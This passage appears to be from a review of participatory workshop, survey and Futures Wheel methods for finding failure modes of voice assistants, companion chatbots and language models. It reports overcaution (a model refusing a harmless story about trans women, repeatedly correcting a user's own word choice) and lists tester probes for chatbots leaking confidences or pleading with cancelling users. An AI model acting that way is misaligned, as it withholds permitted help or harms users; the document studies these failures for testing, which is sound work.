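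The participants' average age was 70. Six of the 13 identified as LGBTQ, at least five had a disability, and everyone who disclosed their income reported less than $50,000 a year. The researchers paid participants after each session and added a bonus for attending all four days, which ten people did. A researcher described the materials to one participant, a blind artist, and helped him with tasks such as cutting tape. Participants rated their confidence with computers at about four out of five on average, so they may have been more comfortable with technology than many of their neighbours.

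Six facilitators, none of them an older adult, ran the sessions, and each team had its own. As So and colleagues acknowledge, the facilitators intervened more than the original method required, which may have affected the balance of power within the teams.

The teams made more than 50 prototypes, but the researchers drew their findings mainly from what people said and did while making them. At least two researchers analysed the recordings, tagging passages by topic and settling disagreements through discussion. One researcher noticed on a recording that a facilitator had misunderstood a participant's idea for checking on people who live alone, and corrected the interpretation. The researchers applied 1,137 tags, including 78 for privacy and 67 for users' control, and took frequency as a sign of importance. Counting tags can rank a serious but rarely mentioned failure low, as can voting with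 sticky dots in a Future Workshop.

### Building a consequence into the product

Haghighi and colleagues call the exercise on the third and fourth days implication design. Their definition, quoted by So and colleagues, is "a design approach towards embedding a technology's ethical implications in its design". In practice, participants who think a device will have some consequence must change the device so that it shows or prevents that consequence.

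Participants feared that Toilet Buddy would expose people's drinking, drug use or sexually transmitted diseases to gossip at the centre. One man made a wand that would flush a "purple haze", a reference to past drug use, out of his body before the toilet could analyse anything. The wand would prevent gossip, but it would also hide the drug use from his doctor, who might then prescribe something that reacts badly with the drugs.

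Some participants wanted the voice assistant to keep everyone who treated them up to date. A mix-up between doctors had once led one of them, a woman with cancer and several other serious conditions, to believe she was on the list for a heart transplant. Participants also worried about health data reaching employers and insurance companies. "What I give to my doctor, I may not want my family to have," one man said.

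A list of wishes can include both "keep my drug use private" and "tell my doctors everything" without anyone noticing the conflict, but someone building a device has to decide where the information goes. One woman gave her device buttons that sent medical information to doctors and financial information to bankers. Her design resolves the conflict by letting the user choose who receives what. It also suggests a failure mode that testers could look for, in which the assistant shares information with someone the user did not choose. The buttons cannot stop a doctor's office from sharing its records with an insurer.

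### What a test of the assistant's replies would catch

An output-level test checks the assistant's replies against the developer's policy. It would have caught some of the failures that participants named for the toilet or the voice assistant, but often only in part.

| Failure that participants named | Would an output-level test catch it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| An employer or insurer learns of someone's drug use | Only if the assistant reveals it when asked, and not if the data leaves through company records | Tracing where the data goes |
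| A relative hears what the user meant only for the doctor | Yes, if testers play several people with different permissions | – |
| A hacker plants false urine results in the record of someone in drug recovery | No, because the assistant would report the planted result faithfully | A security test of the device and its records |
| The assistant nags or passes judgement | Partly, because one reply may seem polite and the twentieth reminder may not | A trial over several weeks |
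| The assistant calls on a service that does not help | No, because the call goes through as intended | Asking residents about the service |
| Relatives leave the caring to the device | No | Following households over time |

A developer's security team could well have thought of the hacker without a workshop, since internal red-teaming can cover more than the assistant's replies. But a security specialist might not have thought of the target, someone in drug recovery, for whom false readings could have serious consequences. For most people, they are a nuisance. The woman who raised this gave developers a reason to test one record more carefully than others.

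It is harder for a developer to foresee that outside services will fail the user or that relatives will withdraw from caring for them. One man would not share data with his building's security staff because he never saw them. A woman doubted that the fire department understood older people at all. An engineer would see connecting a user to the fire department as a safety feature, and the test would pass when the call connected. Another man predicted that family members would "become dependent on the technology to take care of me instead of them," a failure that could not be blamed on any single reply from the assistant.

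Nine participants named privacy as the most important ethical issue. This was the workshop's most prominent finding, but it was less surprising because So and colleagues had already discussed surveillance and consent in existing research on voice assistants. They argue that the concerns about drug use and sexually transmitted diseases were less familiar, because research on older people's health technology usually deals with conventional medical measures. However, nobody gave the same scenario to a professional red team for comparison.

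### Safeguards against people who were absent

Some of the participants' designs would have failed other people. Participants worried about caregivers stealing. One man described caregivers taking patients' medicine for severe pain, and a woman said this happened where she worked. She designed a camera that would count a caregiver's money on arrival and departure. If the caregiver was leaving with more, the device would lock the door and demand the money back. It would do the same to an honest caregiver whom another client had paid in cash between the two counts, or who had just received change from a grocery errand. No paid caregiver was taking part on behalf of the profession, so nobody had much reason to raise this problem.

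Participants were also readier to accept surveillance of others than of themselves. They had designed glasses and an earpiece to make the wearer invisible to the assistant. For homeless people, they suggested implants that could not get lost and a video feed to guard the belongings in a tent. This pattern concerned So and colleagues, who warned that such designs could repeat the oppression participants feared for themselves. Implication design uses cards to make people face a conflict between two consequences, but a consequence for people outside the workshop gets a card only if someone in the workshop thinks of it.

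A more recent study, *Futuring Social Assemblages* (2026), found this problem in AI products that take part in people's social lives. The three-phase design study, with 24 participants, reports privacy harms to "secondary users", who become involved through someone else's use of the product. A caregiver in view of the camera is a secondary user in this sense, as is a neighbour who visits a home where the assistant is listening. The study also found that such products often worsened the personal problems they were supposed to ease.

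### Harms that users already remember

Researchers can also ask people what has already gone wrong. For *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) used flyers around Pittsburgh to recruit 16 people whose voice assistants misunderstood them, giving priority to those with more than one language or culture. In individual sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, participants described a frustrating experience, drew the assistant as a person, wrote it a love letter or a breakup letter, and then composed the messages they wished it would give after a mistake.

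From these sessions, Wenzel and Kaufman identified six kinds of harm caused by poor speech recognition. Some were practical, such as having to repeat oneself or pay full price for a product that works less well. Others were emotional or cultural. One woman had to mispronounce her relatives' names to get her assistant to call them. Drivers described the danger of struggling with voice navigation when they did not know the way.

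The sixth kind, relational harm, best shows what a memory can add to a measurement. A man's grandmother used Siri to make phone calls because she found the screen difficult. Her relatives received calls meant for other people, some at night. The family assumed the technology worked and pressed her to speak properly. When they visited, they found that she had been giving the right commands and Siri was calling the wrong people. They replaced her iPhone with a flip phone.

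A developer could have caught the original fault with an output-level test, by recording speakers with many accents and counting the errors. Earlier researchers had measured a large gap in error rates between Black and white Americans. But a developer would not learn from the error count that a family might blame the grandmother. Knowing this, the developer could have the assistant confirm a name before placing a call, or say that the mistake was its own. Several participants wrote error messages in which the assistant took the blame. Some disliked warm compliments after a mistake, because they did not want a machine or a corporation to sound like a friend.

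Remembered harms have the advantage of having happened, but which ones people report depends on what they think is worth complaining about. None of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants asked for an assistant that was completely fluent or multilingual. One man hoped it might pick up accents "to some extent, not to 100 percent". Wenzel and Kaufman conclude that people whom assistants serve badly had lowered their expectations. Their participants were mostly students in their twenties or late teens, many of Indian background, so other groups may have adjusted their expectations differently.

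### What imagining adds to remembering

Participants in San Francisco also drew much of their speculation from memory, and the futures they imagined included people they already distrusted. The false place on the transplant list and the thieving caregivers came from their own lives or workplaces. A woman who had once been homeless did not want to rely on her landlord to check on her, because she expected the landlord to assume she had abandoned the flat or had a psychiatric episode.

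Participants could not have drawn all the failures from memory alone, though. Nobody in the published account said that a hacker had altered their urine results. The idea combines familiar drug tests with a device that stores the results and that a stranger might access. In the invented housing example, the call-centre worker helped tenants turn complaints about people into predictions about an assistant. In San Francisco, much of this help came from the written scenario, which told participants that the device would collect information and send it to a doctor.

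Imagining also let people raise subjects without talking about themselves. Several participants designed for LGBTQ older adults, but none of the six who had identified as LGBTQ in the survey spoke of their own experience. Role play gave participants a way to address the subject. So and colleagues think being in a group may have kept some of them quiet. Wenzel and Kaufman's individual sessions avoided that pressure, but participants couldn't discuss ideas with each other.

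A scenario can also keep some failures from coming up. The San Francisco group heard about a device that could talk like a human, and hardly any of the fears that So and colleagues report are about an assistant mishearing its user or giving wrong medical advice. Yet four of the 13 participants were Black, and earlier research had found that Black older adults reworded their speech to get health information from voice assistants. Wenzel and Kaufman selected people who had had bad experiences with speech recognition, and the failures those people described mostly involved it. In both studies, the researchers' starting point strongly influenced which failures came up. One remedy would be to ask each participant about a bad experience with an existing assistant before introducing the imaginary one.

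Participants also came to see the imagined assistant as a patient, non-judgemental member of their care team. It was So and colleagues, rather than the participants, who pointed out that this could deceive people, since an AI system has no empathy and depends on organisations that may well judge its users. A group that likes a fictional product may stop looking for faults in it.

Organisers from CCAIS, a British research project on citizen-centric AI systems, held the AI Otherwise workshops in Southampton in December 2024 and January 2025. Participants made a personal AI agent from art supplies and then completed two stories set in 2035, according to the project's workbook, *AI Otherwise*. In one story something extraordinary had happened with the agent, and in the other "something awful" had happened.

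Their ideas came from films and from life. One participant wanted an agent like the moving portraits in *Harry Potter*. Another, whose grandparent had become a full-time carer for the other grandparent, made a robot that could unlock the front door and tell the family that everything was all right. The second design is more useful to a tester, because reassuring the family when something is wrong would be a serious failure that the tester could check for. The workbook contains few awful stories. In one, a household robot has a glitch and cooks the trash instead of taking it out. The story is vivid, but a developer can learn little from it about why the robot would do this or whom it would hurt.

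Even an exercise about failure may not produce a list of faults. In *Hopeful Failure*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2026) found collaborative stories about AI going wrong interesting because the characters rediscovered abilities that automation had obscured. That result is easier for critics of automation to use than for testers.

People's experience also limits what they can imagine. Lu and colleagues describe an earlier project in which Black young people in Chicago had trouble picturing futures beyond existing power structures, even when the researchers asked for utopias and dystopias. This is a serious handicap in a search for radical alternatives, but it matters less in a search for failures, because people will use a new assistant in homes where the landlord, the insurer and the caregiver already have power over them.

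## Consequence-mapping workshops on companion chatbots

In a Futures Wheel, participants list consequences and then ask what each one would lead to, whereas the San Francisco teams listed consequences of a voice assistant and then altered its design. The American futurist Jerome Glenn devised the exercise in the early 1970s, and it now appears in foresight guides from the British government and the United Nations. Researchers have recently applied it to companion chatbots, AI assistants such as Replika that people talk to for company or emotional support. Two of their studies compared groups working under different conditions and counted what each group produced, which few workshop studies do.

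### Three rings

The facilitator writes a change in the middle of a large sheet, such as "Chatbot companions will become mainstream", which Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) used in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*. Participants ask what would happen next and write their answers in a ring around the change. They ask the same question about each answer to fill a second ring, then about each answer in the second ring to fill a third. They include good, bad and neutral consequences, and sort them by colour only after finishing the third ring.

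The table follows three chains outwards from that centre. The chains are invented, and the last column is an addition to the method.

| First ring | Second ring | Third ring | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tell the chatbot things they tell nobody else | A jealous partner wants to know what the user says | The partner unlocks her phone and asks the chatbot about himself | Whether the chatbot repeats confidences to whoever is typing |
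| Users have company at three in the morning | A user stops ringing her sister after a bad day | When she is in danger, nobody close to her knows | Whether, over weeks of distressed messages, the chatbot ever encourages her to tell someone |
| Users grow attached to their chatbot | The company raises the price, since few will leave | A user on a low income borrows money to keep it | Whether the chatbot pleads with users who try to cancel |

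The second chain begins with a benefit, "company at three in the morning". Someone asked to list risks would probably leave it out, and so might never reach the consequence involving the sister. This is the main reason to keep good consequences on the wheel.

The third-ring entries in a Futures Wheel are events in people's lives, which a tester cannot look for directly. The group has to trace each event back along the chain to what the chatbot did, or failed to do, that let it happen. Otherwise, the wheel produces social forecasts instead of failure modes.

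Govers and colleagues also followed what Glenn called the rule of unanimity, under which a consequence goes into the first ring only if everyone in the group finds it plausible. The rule keeps out irrelevant ideas, but it could also let the group veto the first chain if only a participant who has lived with a controlling partner finds it plausible. The Future Workshop's ban on disputing complaints avoids this problem.

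### The Global AI Dialogues

*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes consequence-mapping workshops held with members of the public in July and August 2024, with 30 participants in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. The subject was generative AI in education, public services or the arts, so companion chatbots came up only indirectly, though one opening question was "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?"

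The workshops lasted six hours, or three and a half in Japan. Participants received reading material beforehand and heard short talks on the day. In groups of four to seven, each with a trained facilitator, they used a chatbot and an image generator to make a greeting card from their city, so that everyone had tried the technology at least once. They read summaries of local news stories, including some about failed pilot projects, and chose a topic. Then they mapped consequences on a sheet with four rings.

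When ideas began to run out, the facilitator handed out "risk impulse cards" with critical questions drawn from the research literature and short examples of harm that existing systems had caused. Participants voted for the consequences most worth discussing and placed them on a chart of likelihood and severity. They then chose an aim, listed the people and institutions involved, and worked backwards from a desirable future to the measures it would need. One question on the worksheets was who would not benefit from the aim or might be harmed by it. That question would have been useful in the San Francisco workshop, where a participant designed a door that locks caregivers in.

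The series later grew to 284 people in six countries and expanded to cover facial recognition and related technologies, according to Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags (2025), in *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*. In the surveys that closed the workshops on generative AI, 96 to 100 percent of participants in each country said the technology could be part of a desirable future if it met certain requirements. These included accessibility, privacy protection, safety and robustness, and education in using the technology reflectively. Ullstein and colleagues also report that 93 percent wanted legally binding rules, and that many placed particular trust in an independent regulator.

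A developer's testers could do little with this list, since they already work on "safety and robustness". The organisers wanted to inform policy, and each later stage of the workshop moved participants from particular events towards general measures. Anyone using the format to look for failure modes would learn more from the sticky notes on the rings than from the final recommendations.

The near-unanimous approval also calls for caution. The organisers chose participants from those who had registered and balanced the groups by gender, age and knowledge of AI, but not by attitude towards it. People who distrust AI may be less willing to spend a day at a workshop about it. Each "what if" question also presented the technology as already in place. Hohendanner and colleagues do not claim that the participants represent their countries.

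### Playing the developer

Govers and colleagues studied whether an AI tool helps teams foresee the effects of an AI product. They held five workshops with 28 people to design the tool, then ten more with 54 people to evaluate it. The evaluation is one of the few attempts to compare ways of running these workshops.

Six of the ten workshops dealt with Salieri, a fictional companion chatbot. Two teams used the Futures Wheel, two used Empathy Mapping and two brainstormed freely on a blank canvas. One team in each pair had the AI tool. The other four workshops dealt with a fictional system for allocating donated kidneys and did not use free-form brainstorming. Each session lasted an hour and 45 minutes.

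In Empathy Mapping, a team picks a person the product would affect and writes down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels. Govers and colleagues had each team do this for two people, one they could easily relate to and one they could not.

All the teams had to imagine they were developers at the company selling the product. They looked for risks that a development team could realistically address, and described them clearly enough for another developer to act on. The researchers gave "mental health" as an example of a risk that was too vague, and "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as one that was specific enough. Failure modes need to be described about this precisely, and most workshops never require it. But these instructions also give participants a reason to leave out any risk the company could not fix, or could fix only by not selling the product.

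The participants were also much more like developers than like most of the people a companion chatbot affects. Their average age was 31, all had a degree, and each team included at least two people with a background in computer science. When such a team fills in an Empathy Map for a lonely pensioner, the map contains what educated young adults suppose that person feels.

Five raters with experience in law or AI engineering scored every idea. Govers and colleagues' figures for the chatbot's risks only partly support their claim that structured methods had a clear advantage over free-form brainstorming.

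| Method | Average number of risks | Plausibility (1–5) | Severity (1–5) | Novelty (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |

The Futures Wheel produced 111 risks, far more than either alternative, but the raters did not find them better than the free-form ones. Empathy Mapping scored highest on every quality measure in the table. In the kidney workshops, by contrast, Empathy Mapping produced more risks than the Futures Wheel, 54 against 34, but the raters judged the risks in the wheel's first two rings considerably more severe.

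Plausibility fell from ring to ring in both cases, reaching 2.72 in the third ring for the kidney system. Some decline is expected. If each step has a 60 percent chance of following from the one before, a third-ring consequence has about a 22 percent chance of occurring. A group looking for rare but serious failures should accept those odds, though many of the outer notes will not prove useful.

Each combination of method and AI help had only one team, so one talkative group could account for much of a difference in numbers. Govers and colleagues report statistically significant differences in the ratings, but the model they describe includes the method and the AI tool, not the team. A team with an unusually good writer could therefore make its method look better. The raters were also professionals, and someone who has used a companion chatbot through a bereavement might find things plausible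 that a lawyer does not.

The AI tool appeared in a sidebar, where it offered hints, grouped similar notes and looked up real incidents. For the chatbot, teams with the tool listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Raters found the risks from teams with the tool somewhat more plausible and severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the tool made little difference to the number or severity of the risks. The researchers noticed that the tool's ideas were mostly about what the model could or could not do, while people wrote more about society and the long term.

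Participants disliked an early version of the tool that posted ideas unasked every few minutes, and one called it "patronising". They preferred to think for themselves first and consult the tool when they got stuck. One participant admitted that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said".

Chatbot teams that had the tool also ended up less anxious about the product and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, but reassured teams have less reason to keep looking for failures. Even so, these teams listed more risks than the others.

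### Starting from somebody else's list

Groups find a blank canvas hard to fill and tend to spend their first half hour on privacy and bias. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) tested whether participants get further if they start with a list of risks, and whether the source of the list matters. One of the two lists came from the workshops that Govers and colleagues had run, in a study Quercia also worked on.

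The other list came from simulated stakeholders, which are copies of a language model instructed to answer as people in particular roles. Zhou and colleagues began with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, end user and regulator. In each role, they had the model name others whom the chatbot would affect or who had influence over it. They repeated this with the new roles, merging near-duplicates. The added roles included a parent, a clinical pharmacist and a mental health researcher.

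The program then built a network by linking each role to the roles it had named. Each simulated stakeholder received the risks that its neighbours had suggested and added its own. Zhou and colleagues ranked the risks using betweenness centrality, a measure of how often one member of a network lies on the shortest path between two others. A risk's score was the sum of the betweenness of every role that had raised it. The idea is that someone who connects two otherwise separate groups, as a parent connects home and school, will notice problems that neither group sees alone.

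Five raters scored novelty on a scale adjusted to run from 1 to 5. Risks ranked this way averaged 3.48, compared with 2.32 for a list that a single language model wrote in one go. The product manager's worry about "incompatibility with existing infrastructure" got the lowest possible score, and the parent's worry about unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot got the highest.

These scores show less than they appear to, because the evaluation left out any risk that the simulation generated but no human participant had mentioned. Zhou and colleagues compared the systems by matching what they generated to 244 risks from the human workshops, then used only the 108 (44 percent) that had a counterpart in at least one system's output. The scores therefore show that the network gave prominence to the more original of the risks that people had already thought of. Over-reliance, the parent's top-rated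 idea, was also on the human list.

The remaining 136 human risks are arguably the more interesting result, because they were not matched to any risk from the systems tested. The matching procedure may have missed some pairs, since it considered only the five most similar candidates for each risk. The researchers do not examine what these 136 had in common.

For the second part of the study, Zhou and colleagues recruited 40 young chatbot users, most of them from non-Western backgrounds, in 11 teams of three or four. Half the participants used a chatbot several times a day, and 13 said that technology had harmed them, for example through misinformation or surveillance. Every team read a mock impact assessment of a companion chatbot and then filled in a Futures Wheel. Five randomly chosen teams read a version with risks from the human workshops, while the other six read one with the same number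 of risks from the simulation.

The five teams with the human list produced an average of 15.6 risks, and the six with the simulated list produced 21.1. The whole difference came from the two outer rings, where participants had to say what would happen next. Both sets of teams averaged 5.2 risks in the first ring. The teams with the human list averaged another 5.2 in each of the outer rings, while those with the simulated list averaged 8.7 in the second and 7.2 in the third.

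The lists also influenced the kinds of risks teams named. Teams with the simulated list averaged 3.5 risks about failures and limitations of the AI system itself, while the other teams had none. The teams with the simulated list also named more than twice as many social, economic and environmental harms. Teams with the human list named more risks only on privacy and security. Their list began with hackers and data breaches, while the simulated one began with a chatbot that misses signs that a user is in danger.

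Zhou and colleagues call the differences significant but report no statistical test and no measure of how much the teams varied. These omissions matter because there were so few teams. An extra 15 risks from one team in the larger group would have raised that group's average by 2.5, almost half of the gap. No one rated the new risks for quality either, and the extra ones all lie in the second and third rings, where the raters in Govers and colleagues' study had found risks less plausible.

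Even if the difference is real, the network of simulated stakeholders may not have caused it, because the two lists also differ in style. Many entries on the human list are bare phrases, such as "possibilities of scams" and "difficulties in legislating effectively", while those on the simulated list are mostly full sentences about something happening to someone, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." It is easier to say what happens after a person takes medicine incorrectly than after a difficulty in legislating. Several entries on the human list are also already distant consequences, which leaves less to add. Rewriting the human risks in the style of the simulated ones and repeating the experiment would settle the question with little effort.

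### Who the practitioners were

Zhou and colleagues attribute the human list to 45 "AI practitioners", who had answered advertisements and mailing lists. About 37 percent worked in companies, 43 percent were researchers and 20 percent were students. Some specialised in responsible AI or psychology, and a few represented civil society. All of them used companion chatbots, but nothing indicates that any had built one. They were playing the part of a companion chatbot's developers, as Govers and colleagues had instructed. The label "AI practitioners" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the study compared a company's experts with a new method.

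Zhou and colleagues also say the workshops started from a blank slate, with no risks provided. However, Govers and colleagues list only five chatbot workshops without an AI tool, with 26 participants in total. If all 45 practitioners came from that study, some of them must have had a language model to consult, and others used the Futures Wheel or Empathy Mapping instead of a blank canvas. The human list would then partly reflect AI help and the structure of those methods.

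The finding that starting material shapes what people write still holds, and it is useful to anyone planning a workshop. But the experiment did not test whether affected people find more than developers do, because chatbot users filled in the wheels in both conditions and no team of developers did the same exercise. It also did not test whether either list was better than none, because every team had a list.

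### Groups, and failures that have already happened

Both research teams cite a 1987 experiment by the social psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe, who investigated a finding that had puzzled brainstorming researchers for decades. Four people who think aloud together produce fewer ideas than four people who work alone and pool their results, even after researchers remove duplicates.

Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations. People might try less hard when the group shares the credit, fear what others will think, or lose ideas while waiting for a turn to speak. The waiting, which they called production blocking, mattered most. In one experiment they put participants in separate rooms and used signal lights to make them wait until nobody else was speaking. These participants did about as badly as real groups, even when they could not hear one another.

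In Govers and colleagues' workshops, each team chose one coordinator to enter the sticky notes on a shared screen, so participants still had to wait their turn. Letting everyone write their own notes at once ought to avoid this. Each team also had to agree unanimously on every idea for the first ring, which brings back the fear of judgement.

Brainstorming experiments mostly count ideas on subjects that all participants know equally well. A workshop on an assistant also depends on participants learning from each other. In the invented housing example, the call-centre worker could not have helped the others from a separate room. The experiments are therefore a reason to begin with silent writing, but not a reason to skip the discussion afterwards.

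Research has also examined how the framing of a question affects people's answers. In a Futures Wheel, people ask what would happen if something occurred. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington compared how people explained events that might happen with how they explained events they were told to treat as having happened, an exercise known as prospective hindsight. Participants gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when they treated the outcome as certain. Whether the outcome was set in the past or the future made little difference by itself.

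The psychologist Gary Klein turned this into the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and each member writes down why. In a 2007 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Klein wrote that prospective hindsight improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30 percent. That overstates the result, because the experiment counted and classified reasons without checking whether they were right. Klein and two colleagues later found that students who did a premortem on a university's plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than students who criticised it in other ways. Lower confidence may make people look harder for faults, but it doesn't show how many they find.

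### Running a session

These studies suggest some changes to the usual Futures Wheel, though no study tested them together. Participants could write alone for the first ten minutes, before anyone speaks or sees a list. Instead of requiring unanimous agreement, the group could keep every note and mark any that someone doubts, with the reason. This would keep consequences that only one participant has experienced, and a tester could decide later whether to pursue them.

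A list of risks is probably most useful halfway through a workshop. Hohendanner and colleagues handed out their cards only when ideas ran short, and participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops wanted to use the AI tool in much the same way. Organisers could give different lists to groups working on the same chatbot, so that one list does not limit everyone's ideas. Each entry should be a short sentence about something happening to a person.

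The third ring is a good place for a premortem. Suppose a group has written that a jealous partner asks the chatbot about himself. The facilitator might say, "It is a year from now, and this happened to a friend of yours. What did he type, and what did it answer?" Participants then have to produce an exchange, and a tester can try the same words on the real system. Participants may also realize they do not know what the chatbot remembers, which they can ask the developer.

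The organisers also need to record whether each note came from a participant's own experience, a discussion, a card or an AI tool. Otherwise, nobody can tell later which failures a group found on its own and which it had already read about. Zhou and colleagues' teams, for example, had about twenty risks in front of them before they wrote anything.

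## Trans and nonbinary people define harms of language models

Organisers can only tell what a workshop added if they wrote down what they knew beforehand. Ungless, Dev and colleagues (2025) did part of this in *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices*, a study of how language models' replies can harm trans and nonbinary people. They first looked for harmful behaviour themselves, then surveyed trans and nonbinary people, and then held five workshops with 20 experts from the community. They used the results to build a taxonomy of harms and a toolkit for testing models. Most of the researchers were trans or nonbinary, and they did the work at Google. The study covers replies in English and mainly concerns the United States.

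### What the researchers found first

The researchers read earlier studies and searched a trans Reddit forum to see what its members used chatbots for, which included practising coming out and planning gym workouts. They also looked for requests about trans people in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Then they tried their own requests on Gemini and ChatGPT, some hostile and others practical or creative.

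One model declined to write a story about two transgender women because it was not supposed to produce anything "sexually suggestive". When the researchers asked for five plots for a play about a transgender character called Alex, all five were about his identity, but none were when they left out the word "transgender". Models also gave trans characters former names unprompted, which is a form of deadnaming. In one WildChat conversation, a user taking oestrogen said they didn't mind a particular slur, but the model kept reminding them that the word was derogatory.

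The researchers had seen models refuse to talk about trans people before they asked anyone else in the community, and survey respondents and workshop participants later raised the same complaint. This weakens the case for workshops only somewhat, because these researchers were not a typical red team, and most of them knew from their own lives what to try. A commercial red team might have found fewer of these faults, although it could also have had more time and used automated attacks.

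### What the survey added

A recruitment firm found the survey respondents, and the researchers set minimum shares for trans women, trans men, nonbinary people and people who were not white. The paper's main text reports 120 respondents, but its appendix lists 110 who completed the first part, 104 of whom also completed the second.

The first part of the survey asked about bad experiences with language models, real or imagined. Only 13 of the 110 respondents said they had had a bad experience involving a trans or nonbinary topic, and 24 had never knowingly used a language model. Most of the answers were therefore speculation. Respondents could chat with ChatGPT inside the survey to help them think. They could also click to see examples of harm, which the researchers hid by default to avoid narrowing people's ideas.

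Ungless and colleagues compared the written answers with their own list and counted 13 additional harms. Some are specific enough to test. For example, a model might give unsafe advice about trans medical care, respond positively to someone's suicidal thoughts, or guess a person's gender from their name. Others, such as "lack of true understanding", express general distrust and are too vague to test.

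The 13 harms also include some that were already known, such as misgendering. The researchers had seen models get pronouns wrong before, and they note that most earlier work on language technology and trans people had dealt with misgendering.

### What the workshops added

The 20 workshop participants were trans or nonbinary and had experience of research, advocacy or services for the community, in fields such as housing, health and law. Each received $750 for a three-hour online session. The researchers made sure that no group had only one person of colour, because they worried that white participants might drown that person out.

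Each workshop began with some examples of harmful behaviour on a digital whiteboard, and participants added more. They then discussed the possible consequences of these behaviours for the user and the wider community, much as in a Futures Wheel. They grouped the consequences into themes and voted on which behaviours developers should deal with first. The workshops produced five partial taxonomies, which the researchers merged and arranged under Shelby and colleagues' five kinds of harm.

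The examples on the whiteboard make it harder to tell what participants would have thought of unprompted. For this reason, *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), an earlier survey of 19 nonbinary people who knew about AI, avoided leading questions that gave explicit examples.

Ungless and colleagues list the harms that the survey added but not those from the workshops, and the paper contains only a shortened version of the taxonomy. It is therefore impossible to count all the harms that came only from the workshops. The table gives the clearest examples, sorted by the earliest stage at which the paper reports them.

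| Stage | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Researchers' own search | Refusing a harmless story about trans women; giving a trans character an unrequested former name; correcting a trans user's own use of a slur |
| Survey | Giving unsafe advice on trans medical care; presenting trans people's rights as a matter for debate |
| Workshops | Leaving trans people out of answers about decolonisation; treating life outside two genders as a recent idea; drawing young people away from older members of the community |

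Two of the workshop examples are omissions. A tester who asked about decolonisation without already thinking that trans people belonged in the answer would have no reason to notice they were missing. Workshops seem a promising way to find omissions, since red teams mostly look for things a model should not have said.

The vote produced 13 high-priority behaviours, which the researchers condensed into four pieces of advice. Models should contradict hateful input, portray a wider range of trans people, avoid misinformation (especially unsafe medical advice), and avoid helping political attacks on the community. None of the four is about refusals, although a developer who relied only on the researchers' first findings might well have started with refusals.

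### Patterns that no single conversation reveals

Ungless and colleagues distinguish between pointwise and distributional harms. A pointwise harm comes from a single reply, for example one that contains hate speech. A distributional harm comes from the pattern over many replies, each of which may be acceptable by itself.

Their main example is body size. Survey respondents complained that stories about trans people were mostly about thin white people. One workshop participant had grown up believing that a nonbinary person had to be skinny. Another pointed out that some brands do not make binders (garments that flatten the chest) in the largest sizes, so advice written for a thin reader may be useless to others. A story about a thin trans woman is not wrong in itself, but fat trans and nonbinary characters were almost absent when the researchers had five models write stories. Gemini Pro seemed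 to produce only one clear description of a trans or nonbinary person who was not thin.

A user cannot detect this pattern by reading a few stories. If a tester reads 20 stories that mention a trans character's size and none of the characters is fat, the true share of fat characters could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 300 such stories without a fat character, the tester could say the share is probably below about 1 percent. Workshop participants do not have time to read 300 stories, but they can say which pattern is worth counting.

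The researchers call this finding tentative, and they did not check how often the models described cisgender characters as fat. If fat cisgender characters were just as rare, the pattern would still be a fault, but not one specific to trans people. Ungless and colleagues also let whoever runs the test decide what share of fat characters would be acceptable. It could match the share of fat people in the population, or every body type could be equally likely.

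Reading many replies can also reveal patterns that no participant has mentioned. The researchers noticed that two Gemini models used the word "chrysalis" only in replies about trans and nonbinary people, for example as the name of a lingerie shop or an alien planet. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026) reports a distributional harm to disabled people. When models wrote social media posts in the voices of disabled and nondisabled people, they disproportionately linked topics such as careers and entertainment with nondisabled people.

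### From a statement to a test

One workshop participant wanted "nice cute stories where trans folks aren't dying". Ungless and colleagues used this and similar comments to define a behaviour they called a reductive focus on negative experiences. A text shows this behaviour if it is mainly about bad experiences tied directly to someone's gender identity.

The prompts came from 36 short creative requests in WildChat, such as one for a story about a man who wore dental braces for 20 years. Each request had 27 versions, each with a different phrase for the character, such as "transgender woman", "agender person" or simply "man", for a total of 972 prompts. Because only that phrase changes, a consistent difference between the responses probably comes from the identity.

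The language model Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the texts. Its instructions contained the definition, an example and things to look out for, such as mentions of discrimination or isolation. Its output had to be a one-word answer on whether a text showed the behaviour, followed by a justification.

To check the scorer, two of the researchers labelled about 20 replies for each combination of model and behaviour, and a third resolved disagreements. Across five models and seven behaviours, they checked roughly 700 of 34,020 labels, or about 2 percent. For negative experiences, the scorer's F1 score ranged from 0.75 to 0.88, depending on which model wrote the text. F1 combines false alarms and misses into one number, and a perfect score is 1.

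The meaning of a complaint can shift when researchers turn it into scoring instructions. Participants objected to "inspiration porn", a phrase from disability activism for content that holds people up as inspiring merely for living with a disability. They applied it to stories that treat trans people the same way. But when the researchers used the phrase in the scoring instructions, Gemini checked for disability. The researchers changed the phrase to "inspirational content", and then the human labellers disagreed about whether a story had to inspire its other characters or only its readers.

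The scorer did worst on race and ethnicity, where it counted elves and orcs as races. The researchers advise against using it for that category, so they had no usable test of the complaint that models portray trans people as white.

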